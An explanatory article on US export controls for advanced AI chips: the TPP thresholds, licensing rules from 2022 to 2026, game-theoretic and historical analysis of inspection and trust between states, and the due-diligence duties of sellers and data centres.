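# Export controls on advanced AI chips and models: trust between states and systems of compliance

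## What is controlled, and who has to trust whom

Export controls on advanced AI chips are US government rules on who may buy, receive or remotely use the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The current series of chip controls began in October 2022, with China as the main target. BIS has since extended licence requirements to many countries that are not targets, because chips sold there can be sent on to countries that are. For a time, the EAR also covered some AI models.

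### Why the chips matter

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times. An ordinary computer processor does relatively few of these steps at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many thousands. Developers link thousands of GPUs together for a single training run.

Only a few companies can make such chips, each of which contains billions of transistors and needs specialised high-bandwidth memory that is itself in short supply, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips sold worldwide. AMD is its main American competitor, and both rely on factories in Taiwan. A government with legal power over a few firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply, which would be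 impossible for steel or ordinary software.

The stated reason for using that power is military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state puts commercial technology to military use. A chip that trains a chatbot can just as well train a system for target recognition or help design a weapon, and nothing about the chip itself shows which it is doing.

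### How the rules classify a chip

The EAR sort controlled goods under numbered headings, and the heading for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the two measures on which the heading rests. The first, total processing performance (TPP), combines speed with the length of the numbers the chip works on:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the inputs)

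If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
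| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The heading does not cover chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, if their TPP is below 4,800.

For example, Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Data sheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the A100 does 156 trillion multiply-and-adds per second, which is the figure used in the formula. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 line. The A100 also meets the density test, since 4,992 divided by its area of 826 square millimetres is about 6.0.

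The original 2022 definition also included a condition on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which took the chip out of the definition without changing its arithmetic performance. In 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 under control, and added the density measure so that buyers could not replace a few large chips with many small ones.

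Nvidia then produced the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its density over 814 square millimetres is about 2.9. Both numbers are slightly below the lowest thresholds that would have restricted it (2,400 and 3.2). Neither measure counts memory, though, and the H20 has a great deal of fast memory, which helps in running a model after training. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. Honest exporters can use a published threshold to check whether they need a licence, but designers can also use it to see exactly how strong a chip may be, and BIS has not found a way to allow the first use without the second.

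### Licences, and how far US law follows a chip

An export licence is government permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions. For the chips in question, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks the applicant for a purchase order and the total TPP of the shipment, and it generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The outcome depends largely on the review policy for the destination. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect approval unless officials find a problem. Case-by-case review carries no such expectation, and a presumption of denial is close to a ban. Licence exceptions are standing permissions for transactions that meet listed conditions.

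US export controls also apply abroad. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the underlying statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. Shipping a server from California to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sells the server to a company in Shanghai, the sale is a re-export, and if the buyer hands it to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. The re-export or the transfer can require US permission even if no American takes part.

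Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but US law reaches them in two ways. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if it contains more than a minimal share of controlled US content. The foreign direct product rule can also bring it under the EAR if its maker used US technology, software or equipment. BIS used this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and later applied it to advanced AI chips generally.

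The license requirement for advanced chips depends on a company's ownership as well as its location, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the requirement applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate.

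The controls legally apply to a chip almost everywhere it goes, but BIS learns of a transfer between two firms in a foreign city only if one of them reports it or an investigation uncovers it. Many of the prohibitions also depend on what the seller knew, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that this "knowledge" standard limits how far firms are liable for the end use of their exports.

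### From October 2022 to December 2026

The October 2022 controls required licences for advanced AI chips going to China and Macau. A year later BIS had learned from press reports and other open sources that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. The October 2023 revision, in force from 17 November, changed the definition of a controlled chip. It also therefore extended the licence requirement to countries that the US lists over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, including the United Arab Emirates, unless they also belong to certain groups of close partners. BIS promised a presumption of approval for most of these added destinations, but a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo (group D:5), Macau and companies headquartered in any of them.

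The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further and required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration, with most obligations due to begin on 15 May. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- **The United States and 18 allies and partners**, among them Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Buyers based there could receive chips under a licence exception, after certifying that they would not pass them on outside the group without permission.
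- **Most other countries.** BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation, and then refuse.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau**, for which denial remained the presumption at any quantity.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that each country in the middle tier could receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 TPP each. A government that gave suitable national security assurances could receive up to double that allocation. Single buyers could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large data-centre operators could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad, but an operator based in the top tier could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that tier, and no more than 7%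 in any one country there. American operators had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, for the most powerful closed models.

None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date and after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*) and promised a simpler replacement. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

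The interim lasted eighteen months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the AI Diffusion Rule was still on the books in mid-2026, with the older licence requirements in force beside it. Policy towards China loosened in places. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, which is considerably stronger than the H20. The November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November, formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added controls on remote access, and required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

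### Exporting state and importing state

Each of these rules depends on one party taking another's word for something it cannot check. Three such pairs recur in the evidence. The first is the United States and a country that buys chips under US rules.

The American side cannot see what happens to a chip after delivery. The chip may leave the importing country, change hands within it, or stay in its rack while a Chinese customer uses it over a network. Customs records in the importing country could reveal a re-export, company registers might reveal a transfer, and probably only the data centre's own records would reveal remote use. All of these records are held abroad. The importing government may also have less interest than Washington in investigating, because the law being broken is American and the data centre brings investment.

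The importing country is uncertain about which rules it will face in future. Under the 2023 rule, a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent needed no licence for these chips. The policy then changed three times, though the buyer had done nothing to cause it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put Malaysia under a national cap, the May 2025 announcement removed that prospect, and the November 2026 rule imposed a licence requirement, effective on publication.

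Some of this abruptness is deliberate. When companies asked for longer notice after the 2022 controls, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese users time to stockpile. BIS did allow a four-month delay for the AI Diffusion Rule, citing the need for predictability, but the rule was dropped before the four months ended. Sudden rules are harder to evade, but they give an importing country less reason to believe its access will last.

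### State and company

A seller knows its customers far better than any official does, because it has met them, negotiated with them and perhaps installed the equipment. The state therefore depends on the seller to ask who is really buying and to report the answer honestly, even though doing so may lose it the sale. Failures can last for years. Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million over sales made between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had placed on its list of restricted entities in 2015.

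This distrust extended to Nvidia in late 2026. On 3 December senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China, weeks after he had resigned and returned to the post. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November 2026 rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia's redesigned chips, the A800 and the H20, raise a different issue because they were lawful to sell when the company introduced them. An official who sees Nvidia answer each new threshold with a chip just below it may still conclude that the company will do whatever the text allows, and write the next rule more broadly.

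Companies cannot be sure that the government will apply the rules as written. While the AI Diffusion Rule stood unenforced, they had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the rule's rescission was itself a rule. In the November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Operators that believed their business was lawful in 2025 now have to consider whether BIS agrees.

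### Rival and rival

The United States cannot tell from outside which Chinese buyers are civilian. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian organisations, and that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed end users in China. Even a successful inspection would give little assurance if the user could later share its computing power or models with the armed forces. This difficulty is the main argument for refusing exports to whole countries instead of screening individual buyers. The drawback is that a Chinese hospital or university with no military connection has no reliable way to prove it.

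China also has difficulty reading American intentions. BIS presents the controls as a narrow defence against military use, but it has also written of preserving American technological leadership, and in 2025 the controls became part of trade bargaining. That July BIS withdrew licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. In August it approved sales of the H20 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. If the US will lift a restriction in exchange for magnets or a share of sales, Chinese officials have reason to doubt that the restriction was ever only about weapons, and they have little basis for predicting what the US would offer in return for Chinese restraint.

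Buyers may also distrust the chips themselves. After the H20 approval, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might be using these concerns as leverage to get better chips and technical disclosures. That may be right, but a buyer that cannot inspect every circuit of a rival's product would have reason to worry anyway. Either way, dependence on American chips looks risky to Beijing. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have clearly accelerated China's long-standing drive to make its own.

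## Why controls create a demand for agreements

The importing government could ease the exporter's doubts by opening its data centres to checks, and the exporter could ease the importer's by promising steadier access. The United States and the United Arab Emirates tried to arrange such an exchange for AI chips in 2025. Theory from economics and the study of arms control explains why governments want these bargains and why they often fail to get them.

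### Hidden action

Economists speak of hidden action when one party to a bargain can do something that matters to the other without being observed. In the usual example, a driver with full insurance may take less care, and the insurer sees only the accident. With chips, the importer may be a distributor, a data-centre operator or a government that ignores violations. It can gain by passing chips to a buyer who pays extra because no lawful seller will supply them, while the exporting government sees only the paperwork.

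Export controls can hurt honest importers too. Suppose a sale is worth $1 million to the exporting country if the chips are not diverted, and costs it $4 million if they are. On average, the country gains from selling only if the risk of diversion is below 20%. If officials estimate the risk at 30% and cannot tell which buyers are honest, they will refuse them all, including those that would never resell a chip. An honest buyer would gladly accept inspections in exchange for the chips, so importers have their own reason to want an agreement.

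### When diversion stops paying

The basic inspection game gives a first answer to how much inspection is enough. Let G be a firm's gain from an undetected diversion, L its loss if the authorities catch it, and p the chance that they do.

Expected gain from diversion = (1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive only while p is below G/(G + L). With illustrative figures of G = $150,000 and L = $1.35 million, the threshold is 150,000/1,500,000, or 10%. Above that, a firm that cares only about money will leave the chips where they are.

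The 10% is the combined probability that inspectors visit a site, notice the missing chips and the diverter is penalised. If inspectors visit a fifth of all sites and notice missing chips half the time, they just reach 10%, provided that every case they find is punished. Actual penalties have been large enough to give thresholds near 10%. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* reports that in the 1980s US courts could fine a company up to five times the value of a wilful illegal export, or $1 million if that was more. For a large shipment on which the diverter gains half the value of the goods, the maximum fine gives a threshold of about 9%.

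That calculation assumes the court can collect. A trading company abroad may have no American assets, and its own government may not enforce an American judgment. The table keeps the gain at $150,000 and changes only what the firm stands to lose.

| What the firm loses if caught (illustrative) | L | Diversion stops paying above |
|---|---|---|
| A fine it has to pay, plus lost business | $1,350,000 | 10% |
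| Five years of lawful trade worth $90,000 a year | $450,000 | 25% |
| Seized goods that cost it $300,000 | $300,000 | 33% |
| Only the gain from this deal | $0 | 100% |

The table excludes firms that keep the proceeds even after the authorities identify them, because no chance of detection would deter them. Shell companies nearly fit this description. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War and present-day controls, cites US officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set one up in "mere days", while exposing it may take years.

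One way the exporting state can raise L for a foreign firm is to threaten its future supplies. The National Academies describe American denial orders, under which the Commerce Department publishes the names of offenders and anyone who joins them in a prohibited export also becomes liable. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) generalise the idea to a dominant country that coordinates threats by many suppliers, which may enforce a bargain where formal contracts are weak or politically unacceptable. A large distributor that depends on American technology has a lot to lose from such threats, while a shell company has almost nothing to lose.

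The other way is to enlist the importing government, which has its own customs service, police and courts. A local prosecutor can pursue the owner behind a shell company. This is probably the main attraction of an agreement for the exporting government, since it could move a firm from the bottom of the table to the top.

Inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose that a visit costs $20,000, always detects any diversion, and is worth $1 million to the inspecting government when it detects one. If every firm complies, officials will cut visits to save money, but if visits stop, firms will divert. In equilibrium, officials visit 10% of sites and firms divert 2% of the time (20,000/1,000,000), because at those rates neither side gains by changing. Doubling the penalty, L, to $2.7 million would reduce the visits needed to about 5%, but diversion would stay at 2% because officials would visit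 less often as the penalty rose. A government can do better by committing to visit slightly more than 10% of sites, whatever it expects to find, which makes compliance the firms' best choice. This is a reason to write an inspection rate into an agreement instead of leaving it to each year's budget.

### The seller's commitment problem

Importers have to worry about what the exporter will do once they depend on it. Farrell and Newman (2019) gave this problem its current name, "weaponized interdependence". Global networks of trade, finance and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

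A state can use a hub to cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or to watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. They found that the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. On the internet, Washington could collect vast amounts of information but lacked the domestic institutions to make American companies shut other countries out. Advanced chips show roughly the opposite pattern. The United States can stop sales, a power that frightens buyers, but it sees little of what happens after a sale and so lacks the information to use that power selectively.

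Buyers who fear being cut off look for ways to depend less on the seller. Farrell and Newman report that the 2018 American decision to bar the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They think allies would pose a greater long-run danger to American power if they defected, because they are better placed to build working alternatives.

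*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton and his co-authors, formally models this reasoning. In the model, countries first choose how far to depend on a dominant power, which then makes demands. The most it can demand from a country is the difference between what the country earns with that power's supplies and what it would earn without them.

In an example with invented numbers, a country earns 100 by using American chips. Without them it could earn 40, or 70 if it spent 10 on maintaining another supplier. If it relies wholly on American chips, the United States can demand up to 60, leaving it with 40. If it pays for the alternative, the United States can demand only up to 30, leaving it with 100 − 30 − 10 = 60, so it will pay. If the United States could bind itself never to demand more than 35, the country could drop the alternative and keep 65, while the United States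 would collect 35 instead of 30. Both would be better off because the country would no longer spend the 10.

Once the alternative has gone, however, the United States could demand 60. Its promise has value only if the country would lose more than it gained by breaking it. According to the paper that presents the model, international institutions can make that true, and a dominant power may want rules even when they bind only itself.

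In the simplest version of their model, every country cuts itself off completely from the dominant supplier. That prediction is too strong for chips, because they built that version around financial services, and a country cannot create a rival to Nvidia with a year or two of subsidies. Their finding that power rises steeply as control approaches 100% applies better to chips. If the dominant supplier controls 85% of supply rather than 95%, the extra 10% available elsewhere may be enough for a medium-sized country to withstand a cut-off. An importing country can therefore become much harder to pressure without a complete alternative to American chips.

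### Transparency against security

Rivals rarely sign agreements, even though inspection can deter cheating and a promise of supply can keep buyers loyal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states avoid agreements because inspectors learn about more than compliance. They reject the common explanation that states simply fear secret cheating, since a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

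In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race, and the monitoring state can share the saving as a reward for compliance. The potential cheat will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the total saving from the deal, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. W is the cheat's position once armed, V is its position if the deal collapses, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight the cheat puts on the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. For example, if δ is roughly 1, S = 10, λ = 0.1, W − V = 50 and k = 1, the temptation is 4 and the expected loss is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring must catch at least a third of the efforts that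 have not yet succeeded.

In this model, the punishment for cheating is losing the deal, with no court involved. Losing the deal is usually the only penalty one government can impose on another without a fight.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a conflict, and beyond some point it would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always find a workable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

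Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers did limit large warships, because each could count the others' ships through ordinary espionage, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, though this does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

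They expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, easy to move and hard to tell from civilian goods, and for sites that hold other secrets. Advanced AI chips are small and are themselves civilian goods. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones.

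The severity of the trade-off for chips depends on what the inspector wants to know and where. Counting processors and reading serial numbers in a commercial data centre in Malaysia reveals little of military value. Checking what the processors are computing could expose customers' data and trained models, so the operator would have good reason to object. In a Chinese state laboratory, even a count might reveal something important. An agreement on where chips are should therefore be easier to reach than one on what they do, and easier with an importing country than with China. Chips that reported their own location might make an agreement on location easier still, because inspectors would need to enter buildings less often.

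Politics also affects when states reach agreements. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored deals, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on deals with intensive verification.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the longest test of cooperation among exporters. From 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and, in varying degrees, from China. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, describes an informal body with no treaty and no means of enforcement. Members wrote the agreed lists into their own laws. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception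 for the most sensitive goods. In return, each government knew what the others would refuse to sell and had less reason to fear that they would quietly take its customers.

CoCom had no inspectors, and its members relied on import certificates and delivery verification. According to the National Academies, the government of the importing country took responsibility for preventing re-export to a forbidden destination. Five major allies supported this arrangement, which let them prevent diversion under their own law, but they objected to American claims of authority over re-exports from their territory. Canada, France and the United Kingdom passed laws to protect themselves from those claims.

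In the best-known failure, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Detection was weak, and the sale was uncovered only by an investigation that began after American intelligence analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987. Toshiba had earlier refused such requests. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that it changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment. Because those sales had gone undetected, Toshiba was losing money by following the rules.

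Discipline also weakened openly, with members requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. Casey notes that the United States requested the most exceptions and also used the veto most often, and its partners noticed. Washington tightened and loosened its own controls in response to Soviet trials, invasions and arms talks, and exporters complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it impossible to plan. Congress tried to offer allies something more reliable by directing the President to certify countries with adequate controls and largely freeing trade with those certified. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that the executive branch had not yet certified any country.

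Whether CoCom worked depends on how success is measured. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that, between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the Soviet economy, which struggled to use the technology it obtained. These judgments are compatible, but none isolates the effect of the controls.

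Today's chip controls resemble CoCom in one important way, since a few allied countries again hold most of the technology. Most of the differences put today's controls at a disadvantage. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and can retaliate by withholding minerals. Today's suppliers have no standing body to bring them together, so the United States negotiates with them one at a time, and Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment between one country's announcement and the next.

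Austria is a better comparison for an importing country such as Malaysia than CoCom's members are. It was neutral and outside CoCom, but it enforced supplier countries' re-export conditions because it wanted good commercial relations with the West. Austrian firms certified that they would comply, and the government placed almost no controls on Austrian goods. A country can police diversion without sharing the exporter's view of the rival, if it values access to the technology enough.

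### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and two years later a much wider group founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participating countries, including Russia. Members maintain a common list of arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself what to license. Members cannot veto each other's sales, and no binding rule stops one from approving a sale that another has refused. The arrangement names no target country and has no inspectors.

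A forum as loose as the Wassenaar Arrangement can spread technical standards, and it still updates its guidelines for companies' internal compliance programmes, but it can do little about hidden action or broken promises. Its members now find it difficult even to agree on the control list. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions in 2025, and that a growing number of states and the European Union then adopted the proposed controls on their own.

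Washington has had more success with direct exchanges. When it extended its controls on Russia to foreign-made goods in 2022, it exempted countries that adopted similar controls, and 37 soon committed to do so. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, eleven countries had introduced or announced such controls, and the exception covered 24 technologies. In both cases a government got easier trade in return for a published law. Checking a published law is much simpler than checking where a chip is, though it shows less about whether the controls are enforced.

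Some governments would rather not sign an agreement. Casey quotes a former US official who said that some allies resent the reach of American law, while others welcome it because they share the policy but lack the legal powers or political will to act. Those who welcome it can tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. The demand for agreements is therefore weaker than the theory implies where an ally benefits from appearing to have had no choice.

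### Nuclear cooperation agreements

The United States exchanges supply for inspection most extensively in its civil nuclear trade. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the recipient country before American firms may export reactors or fuel. Since 1978, a recipient without nuclear weapons has had to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all its nuclear material. It also promises not to use American supplies for explosives, and not to pass them on, enrich them or reprocess them without American consent. If the recipient tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the supplies back. The inspectors work for the IAEA, which may make them more acceptable than officials from the supplier's government.

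The United States adopted the strict terms because of India, which in 1974 exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided and that used American heavy water. India had promised peaceful use, and it stretched that promise by calling the explosion peaceful. No international inspectors monitored the reactor. Congress responded with the 1978 conditions and applied them to existing trade, including the fuel that the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply for India's Tarapur power station. India refused the new safeguards, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. When India and the United States signed a new agreement in 2008, India obtained assurances about fuel supply and American support for a strategic reserve, as would be expected of a buyer whose supplier had changed the terms before.

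Chips lack several features that make these agreements workable. Reactors are large, few and fixed in place, and inspectors can weigh, seal and film the fuel. Coe and Vaynman note that producing bomb material is slow and hard to disguise, whereas turning it into a weapon is a small activity that could take place at many military bases. Chips are more like the weapon stage in this respect. A reactor also needs fresh fuel regularly, which gives the supplier continuing leverage, while a chip can run for years without its maker's help. The right to demand the return of what was supplied is also less useful for chips, because a recovered chip may be nearly obsolete and any model it trained will remain. No equivalent of the IAEA exists for computing.

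### The 2004 understanding with China

The closest precedent for inspecting American technology inside China is an exchange of letters from April 2004 between the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce. It allows American officials to visit Chinese companies that have received licensed goods, to confirm that the goods are there and that the stated user has them. The Chinese ministry arranges the visits, and its officials accompany the American officials. Since 2007, exporters have also needed an end-user statement from the ministry for many licensed shipments worth more than $50,000.

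This arrangement protects China's security but reduces transparency. The ministry decides when a visit happens, and a company that gets notice has time to prepare. Delays became so long that in February 2022 BIS placed 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List, which restricts trade with companies it could not check. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could add a company to the Unverified List after 60 days without a visit, and to the much more severe Entity List after another 60. By mid-December, after a series of successful visits, BIS had removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List.

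The inspection game would predict this response, because refusing a visit had suddenly become harmful to companies that Beijing wanted to protect. But pandemic restrictions had also delayed visits, so the threat may not explain the whole change.

The understanding applies only to licensed exports with a declared user, so it does not cover smuggled chips. It became more relevant to AI chips once BIS made licences possible for the H200 class, because an official could in principle visit a licensed buyer and count the chips, though a count would not show who was using them over a network.

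## What the rules and licences require of sellers and data centres

BIS can visit only a small share of the places where chips end up, so it relies on the companies that sell and host the chips to find out who uses them. The EAR determine how thoroughly those companies must check, and individual licences add duties.

### Knowledge and red flags

Some licence requirements depend only on the item and its destination. A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it believed it did not need one, a rule lawyers call strict liability. Other requirements depend on who will use the chip or for what purpose, and most of these apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the fact that makes the sale unlawful.

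Under the EAR, a seller can know a fact without being certain of it. Knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and officials may infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. A distributor that suspects a Singapore customer of buying for a Chinese laboratory, and completes the sale without asking, may therefore have known about the Chinese end user in the legal sense.

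BIS's KYC guidance, printed as a supplement to the EAR, sets out a procedure for sellers. A red flag is any circumstance suggesting that goods may be headed for an improper user, use or destination. Long-standing examples are a customer refusing to describe the end use, declining routine installation, or giving a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. A seller that sees no red flag may generally accept what the customer tells it. A seller that sees one must inquire, and if doubts remain, it must drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. Sellers may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff not to discuss end use with customers. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding unfavourable information as a reason for a heavier penalty.

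BIS has added to its list of red flags over time. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports eight additions in December 2024. In May 2025 BIS published red flags specific to AI chips, including a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. A seller can check for this with arithmetic. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them can draw 0.7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A buyer with a small rented office cannot be running them there.

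The knowledge standard protects a seller that asks ordinary questions and receives consistent lies. It also gives the seller little reason to ask more than it must, since further questions may reveal a fact that stops the sale. In September 2025 BIS tried strict liability for customer ownership. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign firm in which they own a stake of 50% or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Strict liability makes sellers trace ownership as far as they can, but it can also penalise an honest seller whose customer's owners hid themselves well.

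### Validated end users

Under the validated end user programme, which dates from 2007, a buyer accepts more scrutiny in return for easier supply. Once BIS and other agencies approve the buyer, sellers can ship it agreed goods without a new licence each time. BIS opened the programme to data centres in autumn 2024. To apply, an operator must describe its physical and computer security, disclose its customers and agree to visits by US officials. Once approved, it must keep an inventory of the controlled chips it holds and report to BIS regularly.

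An inventory log commits the operator to a specific number of chips. An inspector who counts 900 chips where the log lists 1,000 has evidence of a violation. Without the log, the inspector would first have to work out how many chips had arrived. The log cannot prove that the chips are there, however, because a dishonest operator can falsify it.

The AI Diffusion Rule split the data-centre authorisation into two types. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a company based in the top tier of countries could obtain a single "universal" authorisation to build data centres around the world. Companies from most other places, excluding Macau and Country Group D:5, could obtain a "national" authorisation. The baseline security duties were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells, eight months after the rule's main compliance date. Well before then, BIS announced that it would not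 enforce the rule, so its most detailed security scheme for foreign data centres never operated. On the day those duties would have begun, BIS published a rule that placed some similar duties on buyers in China.

### H200-class chips for China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000, and Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. The bandwidth limit partly corrects the weakness that the H20 exposed in the older thresholds.

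The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Read literally, this condition excludes any new chip that a company designs for Chinese customers to fit just under the limits.

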